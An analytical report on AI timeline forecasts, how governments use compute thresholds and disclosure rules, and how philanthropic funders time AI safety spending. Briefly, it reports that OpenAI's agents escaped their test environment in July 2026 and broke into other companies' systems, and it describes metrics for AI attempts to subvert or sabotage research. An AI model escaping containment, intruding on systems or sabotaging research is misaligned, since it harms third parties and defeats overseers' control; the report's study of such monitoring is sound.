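At 65%, the forecast date for automating coding moves from the start to the end of 2027. Adjusting for slower growth in compute and staff moves it to mid-2028.

The 65% is an average of very different results. In the scenario, the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the team's published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories rather than individual predictions because seven of the 15 predictions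 concerned compute. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

By August 2026 the team's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may be because the team no longer graded the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. The grades also cover only the part of the scenario in which AI helps researchers moderately, so they do not test the scenario's most consequential claim, that automated research would lead to superintelligence within about a year.

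Other forecasters made different errors, so readers can't correct forecasts by subtracting a constant bias. Participants in a survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence also overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue. In 2026, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts underestimated time horizons.

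The AI Futures team's forecast dates have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put the automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. Three months later, the team moved its dates earlier in response to new evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

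The forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months because of METR's enlarged set of tasks and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation at four months per doubling, that cut moves the forecast date for an Automated Coder about six months earlier.

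The August update moved the medians slightly earlier again, and the AI Futures Project had published no further revision by late November. Judgment still plays a large part in these dates. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. The team said in August that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments to slow development should expect later dates.

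### Why the trend might break

Sceptics argue that the inputs cannot keep growing at their present rates. The largest training runs take up a larger share of new chips each year. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032.

Epoch AI examined such limits in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It extended the trends in training compute, electricity and data to 2030, asked what could interrupt them, and found that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome. It also estimated what continued growth would mean for software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. The report is a good argument against expecting physical limits to stop progress within a few years, but it is weaker evidence about growth after 2030. Continued growth also depends on investors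 deciding that each larger training run is worth paying for.

A slowdown would delay the dates by a limited amount. In the 2,000-hour example, suppose the doubling time is four months for the first year and eight months after that. Reaching the horizon then takes 3.6 years instead of 2.3, which moves the date from August 2028 to late 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues also reply that most of the progress in their simulations comes from better software. But developers need compute to test new methods, and when the team added this constraint to its model, the forecast date moved back by about a year.

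A related argument is that the recent speedup was a one-time gain. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, but according to Epoch AI, models not trained to reason have improved by only six points a year. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought developers had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He expected a slowdown within a year or two, because developers would not be able to keep expanding it that fast once it took up most of their training compute. Three months later, he had instead shortened the doubling time he assumed. The slowdown had not arrived by then, though his explanation may still be right.

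Other sceptics doubt that more of the same training will ever be enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. Supporters of extrapolation reply that performance has improved predictably with compute over many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo adds that developers have overcome one supposed limit after another. He takes seriously two that remain, difficulty learning continuously on the job and difficulty learning from few examples, but thinks AI might automate most AI research without matching people at either skill. Past success is a reason to doubt any particular claim of a permanent limit, but it doesn't show that improvement on known tasks will extend to unfamiliar ones. New results on unfamiliar, multistep problems could help settle that question.

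Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. It cites this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, and better scores alone will not resolve that disagreement.

Revenue gives some evidence of AI's practical value, because customers pay for work rather than benchmark scores. In late 2025, the leading developers earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. If that continued, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues give this calculation some weight but note that every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. Revenue is therefore better evidence that AI is useful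 now than that it will soon do most work. Adoption can also take much longer than invention. American factories saw widespread productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after they began to adopt it. Software spreads faster, but a forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive still doesn't give the date of transformative AI.

### What nobody has checked

Forecasters of human-level AI have no track record of predicting it, because it has not happened. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from predictions that had already failed. Success on short-term questions is some evidence of skill, but a forecaster who is good at predicting next year's scores may still misjudge what they will lead to.

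Few people have checked the models either. Single teams or individuals usually build them, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic effort by outsiders to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Such checks matter, as the AI Futures Project's corrections to its own 2025 model show. The model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast forever, although discoveries get harder to make. It also had a bug in how it estimated the speed-up from future AI models. Correcting how it treated automation moved the median date about two years later.

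Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust, and specific dates as weak. They rate the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. That rating may be too high, since the people behind all three follow the same model releases and read each other's forecasts. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that chipmakers planned around. A forecast of an early date for advanced AI could likewise attract investment that helps developers meet it.

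Forecasters may also lack measurements when they most need them. Longer tasks cost more to build and to time, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027. METR has since added much longer tasks, but forecasters still need reliable measurements of very long tasks to distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth, because the two look alike at first.

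## How do governments use the evidence?

Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should collect their own figures on AI instead of taking them from others. They wrote that AI products such as facial recognition had taken governments by surprise, although researchers had been working on them for well over a decade, and that calling in experts after each surprise was too slow.

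Some researchers have wanted governments to measure AI systems repeatedly. In 2018, a project called Gender Shades found that commercial facial analysis systems worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Because companies update their systems all the time, a product that passes an occasional audit like these may fail a year later.

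Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the questions and keep the core data, even if universities or companies did some of the work. This would train officials to understand the technology, and the work would continue if a think tank closed. They warned that a government might set up a measurement body that has no link to decision-makers or produces information they can't use. They therefore recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a clear policy problem and to officials who wanted the answer.

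They predicted that without such a programme, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, and surprises would lead to hurried and badly informed laws. They also expected private companies to fund measurement that served narrow commercial interests. The information gap has grown, since developers publish less about their best models than they used to. The prediction about private funding has come true only in part, because nonprofits such as Epoch AI and METR produce much of the data.

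They assumed that governments would need no more access than an ordinary customer has, apart from some confidential sharing on security matters. That was reasonable for testing facial recognition products, but it no longer holds because AI companies now use some of their most capable models internally before customers can buy them.

Governments can use evidence about AI by citing it, writing a measured quantity into a rule, or changing a decision because of it. Citations and rules are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that evidence changed a decision, because officials seldom say what they would have done without it.

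### Compute thresholds

Several laws set thresholds for one measured quantity, training compute. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also use 10²⁶ FLOP.

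*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains the appeal of these thresholds. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, regulators can verify it afterwards, and small companies and universities can't afford enough compute to reach the threshold. But compute measures the size of a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model is. The article therefore treats a threshold as a filter for selecting models to examine more closely, and recommends a way to update it.

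The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might be the one needed to cure cancer, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. This is a strong objection to a ban on models of that size, but a much weaker one to a reporting requirement. KSL also reports that the people who drafted such rules admitted that 10²⁶ FLOP was an imperfect way to separate the best models of the time from the next generation. That threshold was about five times the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4.

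KSL also described 10²⁶ as a number of calculations per second, when it is the total for a whole training run. The US government had a separate threshold for speed, which Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives as 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The government would have learned who could train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, even if they had not yet started.

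The Commerce Department sent AI companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024). In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports on companies' training plans for the next six months, how they protected their models from theft, and whether tests had found dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The department would have kept the answers confidential. It could also have changed the threshold for which models were covered, as Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, noted. But the department never finalised the rule, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

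The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Trump had already revoked the order by then, so no released model in Epoch AI's data crossed the threshold while the order was in force. The order could still inform the government during that time because it covered plans as well as finished models.

### How a fixed threshold ages

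By June 2025, over 30 models were above the EU's threshold, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and developers had announced roughly two a month in 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A rule that covered one model when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 may thus cover hundreds by the end of 2028 without any change to its wording.

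Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar projection for a threshold of 10²⁶. The researchers first projected the largest training run of each year from investment, hardware prices and training time. They then projected the number of notable models, assumed that their compute would be distributed below that maximum roughly as in the past, and counted the models above the threshold. The median projection was about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure fell to 61 if investment levelled off and rose to 528 if it boomed and more companies trained very large models.

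These counts leave out some models that a regulator might have to consider. They cover only notable, publicly known models, and Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants as one. When measuring training compute, researchers usually count only the final pre-training run, but the EU also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. This difference matters more as developers use more compute for post-training.

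Outside estimates are also too uncertain to show whether many of the models are above the threshold. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵, but rated its estimates as high-precision for only nine of them. For eight, it gave no figure and relied on the model's performance and the developer's resources. It listed another 22 as probably below the threshold but possibly above it.

Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴, and so wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. A regulator can use such estimates to judge roughly how many models to prepare for, but it needs the developer's own records to decide whether a particular model is covered.

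A compute threshold can become too low or too high over time, depending on what legislators want it to cover. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold that starts level with the largest run will be only a tenth of the largest run's compute 17 months later. Legislators would have to keep raising it to cover only a few developers. But better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they do so threefold a year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023 would have needed only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2026, so a threshold meant to cover all models with that capability would have to keep falling.

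Whether a government should raise or lower its compute threshold depends on the purpose of the law. It can raise the threshold along with the frontier if it wants early information about the newest capabilities, but it has to lower the threshold to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international ban on training above a set amount of compute. He points out that the limit would have to fall as methods improved, until even small clusters needed monitoring. Preventing a dangerous model from being trained would still be easier than controlling it afterwards, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running a copy may take only a few.

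The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The counts are a good reason to review it, but there is no public sign that any government has yet changed a threshold because of them.

### Shared assessments and government tests

Governments also commission summaries of the evidence. The broadest is the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from representatives of about 30 countries. It describes what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and leaves the choice of policy to governments. Its data come partly from Epoch AI and METR, so it doesn't independently confirm their figures.

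The report gives officials from different countries a useful common starting point when they negotiate. But it only cites the data. Showing that the data changed a decision would require an example of a government that adopted or dropped a measure because of the data.

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models itself and also analyses other people's data, including METR's time horizons. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. With access to models before release, its staff can get information earlier than Epoch AI or most academics. The institute is close to the in-house capacity that Whittlestone and Clark recommended. However, published trend reports don't show what ministers did with the findings.

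The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones and found the DeepSeek models weaker in both performance and security. Such a test can help agencies decide which models to buy or allow on their networks. But the Commerce Department promotes American industry, which competes with DeepSeek, so the results would be more convincing if an independent body repeated the test.

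The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and funding for 184 staff. It considers CAISI's independence and access to decision-makers more important than its size, and recommends a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. It also proposes placing CAISI staff inside AI companies. These proposals address the danger Whittlestone and Clark described, that nobody in power will listen to a measurement body.

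An international network of institutes for measuring and evaluating AI has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Institute for Progress suggests that they should agree on methods with similar institutes elsewhere, such as in China. Shared methods could make the evidence much easier to use, because a test's result can depend on the software that lets a model use tools and on how the evaluator sets the task. Without a common method, two governments might disagree about a model only because they tested it differently.

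### Chips, electricity and the economy

American export controls also use measured quantities, defining restricted AI chips partly by their computing performance. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework added a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models needed controls. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the framework, just before companies had to comply with most of it.

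Data on how well the controls work are much weaker. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling supports the case for better enforcement, but its range is too wide to show whether a rule change reduced smuggling, unless the effect was very large. The Institute for Progress recommends that the government track sales of American chips. This would give officials shipment data to compare with outside estimates based on court cases and press reports.

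Counting chips also helps energy planners. In a 2024 report to Congress, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used server shipments to estimate that data centers consumed 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. It projected that they would consume between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The range is wide because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would buy or how heavily they would use them. Utilities risk leaving customers to pay for unused power plants if they build too much, or having to turn data centers away if they build too little. Data on actual construction can narrow the range as 2028 approaches.

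Central banks need to know how much AI affects productivity and jobs. Economists at the Federal Reserve have used the Census Bureau's survey of firms to track AI adoption. The survey provides little information about productivity, and a change in its wording in November 2025 interrupted the series. The use of this data in analysis does not show that a central bank has set interest rates differently because of it.

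### Proposals for triggers

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. In August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, proposed how this might work. The government would first specify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to safety work or to products that spread the benefits of existing AI.

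The report contains 23 recommendations that are meant to be worth adopting even if the risks turn out to be small. Five years after his paper with Whittlestone, Anthropic co-founder Clark wrote in his newsletter that the recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options as AI becomes more powerful (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*).

Fist, Khan and colleagues base their case for preparing now partly on how quickly AI capabilities are doubling. Their report cites METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and says that software engineering capabilities are doubling roughly every seven months. The shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, adds a doubling time of five months for cybersecurity. Seven months is close to METR's trend since 2019, but the same METR publication gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024.

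The difference matters for a government that needs time to act. If a law takes two years to pass and implement, a doubling time of seven months means time horizons would grow 11-fold in that period. They would grow 64-fold with a doubling time of four months, which is closer to recent estimates, and almost 300-fold with one of 89 days. The newer data therefore strengthens the report's argument for preparing early. A policymaker who relied on the seven-month figure could badly overestimate how much time was left.

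The evidence about automated research was mixed in August. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. The institute also cited a simple METR forecast that AI would automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In October, METR's investigation of Anthropic found faster progress on the company's own capability index. A government relying only on the public data in August would have missed this possible early sign of acceleration.

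The report gives examples of possible triggers but does not propose any of them. One is an unusually fast rise in scores on benchmarks that are not yet saturated. Another is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Others include someone using an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with inexpensive equipment, and an incident in which a model causes more than a set amount of harm.

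A trigger based on events would be easier to recognise, but the government might act only after the danger had become real. A trigger based on the speed of progress could give earlier warning but would be harder to measure. If a law took effect when progress doubled, METR's estimate for Anthropic would not be precise enough to show whether the law applied, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. Legislators would have to decide in advance whether to act on the central estimate or only when the whole interval was above the threshold. Waiting for the whole interval would cause fewer false alarms but more delay.

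The Institute for Progress accepts that slowing research has drawbacks, including delayed medical advances, but argues that unprepared governments may respond to a crisis with something worse, such as a ban on new data centers. This is a good reason to work out the thresholds beforehand, though it doesn't show that governments would choose good ones. The think tank is also not certain that the benefits of slowing research outweigh the drawbacks.

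### Measuring the automation of AI research

A government would need better measurements before it could use such a trigger. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 metrics of how much companies automate AI research and what follows from it. Two months earlier, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop about the subject, had also identified the need for better information. The Institute for Progress drew on that report for its own list of what companies should disclose.

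Benchmarks can show whether a model could do research tasks, but not whether a company lets it do them. Chan and colleagues therefore also want data on how companies work, particularly on the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow this gap by checking code or keeping detailed logs, but it could also widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or by leaving researchers with too little practical experience to notice mistakes.

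The authors recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry so that rivals can't identify individual companies. They suggest starting with four metrics:

| Metric | What an increase could mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | Machines are doing more of the work | Chips may have become more expensive, or training runs larger |
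| Share of compute used to run models inside the company | AI is doing more research | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People need to check more of what AI does | Staff may not know or admit how much they relied on AI |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Models have become less trustworthy | The company may only have become better at detecting attempts |

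The metrics are more useful together. If AI takes part in more important decisions and a larger share of its work has defects, the company has more reason to worry than if only one of these figures had risen. For another metric, which tests the safeguards directly, researchers tell a model to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's systems and record how often the company catches it. A high detection rate is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often models attempt sabotage without being told to.

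Companies already publish a few figures. Chan and colleagues report that Google's parent company has said AI generates half of Google's new code. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At $600 a day, the total over 250 working days would be $150,000.

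These numbers are good evidence that researchers use AI heavily, but much weaker evidence that research has become faster. A company can generate twice as much code without making twice as many discoveries, and a researcher can spend $7,000 a day on agents whose work is useless. The figures are also hard to compare, because one company measures code and the other measures spending. Chan and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to publish strong benchmark results and can leave out weak ones.

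A company that now advertises how much research it has automated would have a reason to report less if a high figure triggered restrictions. It might classify an AI agent's work as assistance instead of automation, or divide a large project into smaller ones. A regulator would then need the right to inspect the company's records, or at least independent evaluators who could inspect them.

### What companies must disclose

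Outsiders can't see how an AI company divides its compute between research and customers, how capable its unreleased models are, or how often people check the work of its agents. In the United States, few laws require companies to publish this information, according to the Institute for Progress.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their approach to managing risks, including risks from models they use only internally. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Neither law requires developers to disclose how much of their research they have automated. According to the Institute for Progress, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broken into other companies' systems.

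Members of Congress have introduced three bills that would go further:

| Bill | Introduced | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Stronger protection for people who report security flaws, violations of the law or dangers to the public |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | Reports about internal models, including any that can, without prompting, greatly speed up or automate AI research |
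| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | A public account of how risk assessments affect internal use, confidential summaries of catastrophic risks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering automated research directly. However, a company would have to decide when a model "materially" speeds up research, and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers differ by a factor of almost four. Unless the government defined a test, developers could apply different standards in good faith. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem by requiring reports of incidents, which are easier to recognise. But it would provide less information about a gradual increase in automation that had not yet caused harm.

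The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish data on research automation voluntarily and would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and documents describing how models should behave. Public data would let outside researchers check the trends. Chan and colleagues emphasize confidential reports more, because some of the most informative figures are commercially sensitive. Confidential data may be more complete, but outsiders can't check the conclusions the government draws from it.

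OpenAI says it plans to remain transparent about its progress even without a legal requirement, while protecting security and proprietary information. But if a company can choose what to protect, it is hard to tell whether a figure is missing because it would help a rival, because nobody measured it, or because it looked bad. A legal duty to report a few metrics in the same way each quarter would remove much of that doubt, even if the government kept the individual reports secret.

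## How do philanthropic funders use the evidence?

A philanthropic funder can act on a forecast within weeks because, unlike a government, it doesn't have to pass a law first. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of the money it gives away comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving publishes its reasons for large changes in its giving, so outsiders can see some of the conclusions it draws from the data.

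Luke Muehlhauser, who manages a philanthropic funder's grants on AI governance and policy, calls AI timelines a "key crux" for the funder's AI strategy, meaning that different timelines would lead to a different strategy. He says that an updated analysis of timelines has often taken parameter values from Epoch AI's reports. Epoch AI printed his statement in a report that also asked for donations, so it had a reason to choose a flattering one. The statement is still good evidence that the funder uses the data in its forecasts, though Muehlhauser doesn't name a grant that depended on the data.

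Timelines affect how fast a funder should spend and whether it should back projects that produce results quickly or slowly. They also affect whether it can wait for good applications or has to found new organisations itself.

### Spending now or later

Suppose a funder's money earns 7% a year and becomes useless once transformative AI arrives, because by then it is too late to influence the outcome. If the chance of arrival during the next year is p, a dollar held for that year is worth

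1.07 × (1 − p)

Waiting pays only if the result is above 1, so p must be below 1 − 1/1.07, or about 6.5%. If the yearly chance stays the same, 6.5% puts the median date about ten years away. The table shows what other median dates imply for a funder deciding in late 2026:

| Median date | Yearly chance of arrival | Value of a dollar held for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15.9% | $0.90 |
| 2036 | 6.7% | $1.00 |
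| 2042 | 4.2% | $1.02 |
| 2050 | 2.8% | $1.04 |

AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 as the date for machines that can do every task, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for AGI. Neither group was asked about transformative AI, but a funder that used either date for it would keep some money for later. A funder that expects transformative AI around 2030 loses ten cents on every dollar it holds for a year.

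The rate of return also matters a great deal. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, or about 22% a year. No funder can count on that rate, but one who could would do better to wait until the yearly chance reached 18%, which corresponds to a median only three and a half years away. A fortune that grows because AI companies do well will also grow fastest when there is least time left to use it.

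The example also assumes that every dollar does the same amount of good. In practice, a funder that tries to spend everything this year will run out of good projects. Some of this year's grants also train people and build organisations that can use next year's money, which is a reason to start early even with long timelines. But a funder might get a clear warning shortly before transformative AI arrives, which is a reason to keep some savings.

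### A fuller model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that includes most of these complications. In it, a single funder holds all the money for AI safety and divides its spending between research and influence over AI development. Both have steeply diminishing returns. Their best guess is that the research gained in a year rises with spending to the power of 0.3, so doubling that research takes ten times the money. For influence the power is 0.2, so doubling it takes 32 times the money. These diminishing returns are a strong reason to spread spending over several years.

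Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research lasts longer. The two together make up preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder looks for the spending schedule that gives the highest total, over all future years, of

chance that AGI arrives that year × chance that it then goes well × discount

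The discount is 2% a year and mainly represents other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Cook and Corlouer's results depend on the median date for AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI safe. These are the approximate shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of safety | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
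| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending at every level of difficulty. Greater difficulty calls for faster spending when timelines are short but slower spending when they are long, probably because of the S-shaped curve. When safety is hard, a little preparedness achieves almost nothing, so the funder has to reach the steep part of the curve before AGI arrives. That means spending heavily at once if the median forecast for AGI is 2030, but saving until there is enough money to get there if it is 2050.

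At the time, donors in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, were spending at most 3% of their AI safety money a year. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the model's measure of success by 39% with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a 2050 median and hard difficulty. In the second case the best rate was already close to 4%, so the small gain doesn't show that spending too fast would be harmless. Simply spending whatever the capital earns was typically only 5% to 15% worse than the best schedule.

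That rule would have meant spending a lot in 2022, because Cook and Corlouer assumed that capital was growing by 20% a year. With slower growth, the best spending rate falls, because a funder can give away a fifth of its capital every year without getting poorer if the capital grows by 20%, but not if it grows by 5%. The simple example suggests the opposite, that a lower return is a reason to spend sooner.

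The model's inputs are much weaker than its mathematics. It has about 40 parameters, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The starting capital came from an estimate of the movement's wealth in which more than half belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it barely accounts for research that others fund. If governments or companies will do most of the research anyway, the funder's schedule matters much less.

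A reader in the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount for catastrophes unrelated to AI was far too high. Lowering it would slow the recommended spending. The same reader noticed that the model's funder spends most heavily only after the most likely year for AGI has passed, and asked whether this was "a reductio against the model". It isn't necessarily one, because capital can grow faster than the chance of arrival falls, which gives the funder a reason to wait. But a real funder who followed that schedule would have to be very confident in the growth rate.

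An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives a quite different best spending rate, at or below 5% a year even with aggressive timelines, though the author says the model is not correct. In both models, the best rate is higher when timelines are shorter, so that conclusion is fairly secure. The rate itself is uncertain, because these two reasonable models differ by a factor of seven for a funder with short timelines.

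Cook and Corlouer also modelled a warning that AGI is coming. If the funder gets the warning six months ahead and can spend a tenth of its money in that time, the measure of success rises by 36%. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, it rises by 56%. Surprisingly, a funder that expects a warning also does best to spend more before the warning arrives. These gains depend on the funder recognising the warning and having somewhere useful to send the money, both of which the model assumes.

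### Quick projects and slow ones

The same forecasts affect what to fund. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a note that the research organisation calls rough, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less in the 2027 world, because the students will not have started their careers in time. Support for politicians in junior offices is also worth much less, because they need years to reach influential ones. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth the most if time is short.

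The choice between quick and slow projects depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive soon and how much each project would achieve in either case. Suppose a quick project does three units of good if transformative AI arrives within five years and one unit if it arrives later, since its researchers can then move on to other problems. A slow project does nothing if AI arrives within five years and three units of good if it arrives later. If q is the chance of arrival within five years, the quick project's expected value is 3q + (1 − q) and the slow project's is 3(1 − q). These are equal at q = 40%. A funder whose estimate is near 40% should probably support both kinds, because the best projects of each kind will be better than the weaker projects of the other.

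One project that Coefficient Giving funded took years to grow. According to the funder's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that some students were then running on the side. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A new programme that grew at the same pace would reach that size around 2033, which is too late if transformative AI arrives in 2030. Expanding an existing programme, however, may take only a year or two.

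Forethought argues that experienced researchers who can start at once have the most influence over the risk of an AI takeover if timelines are short, while funders have more influence if AI research is automated around 2035. With only a year or two left, there would be too few organisations and trained people to absorb tens of billions of dollars. In Cook and Corlouer's model, saving money for later is rarely the better choice when AGI is likely soon. The two disagree partly about how quickly money can turn into useful work, which neither has measured. Forethought's argument is still compatible with making some grants now, because organisations that will be large in 2035 have to start some years earlier.

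Funders face the same problem when they help found organisations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the same letter that helping to create an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar at first than renewing a grant, but can lead to more growth and impact later. Waiting for applications takes less staff time, but it leaves gaps wherever nobody suitable applies. Short timelines leave less time both to wait for the right applicant and for a new organisation to achieve enough to justify the effort.

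### Coefficient Giving's AI budget

In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some of his teams would put their limited time into new organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. Six months later the picture was very different. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work:

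| Year | Committed | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | |
| 2025 | $351 million | 2.1 times |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | at least 2.8 times |

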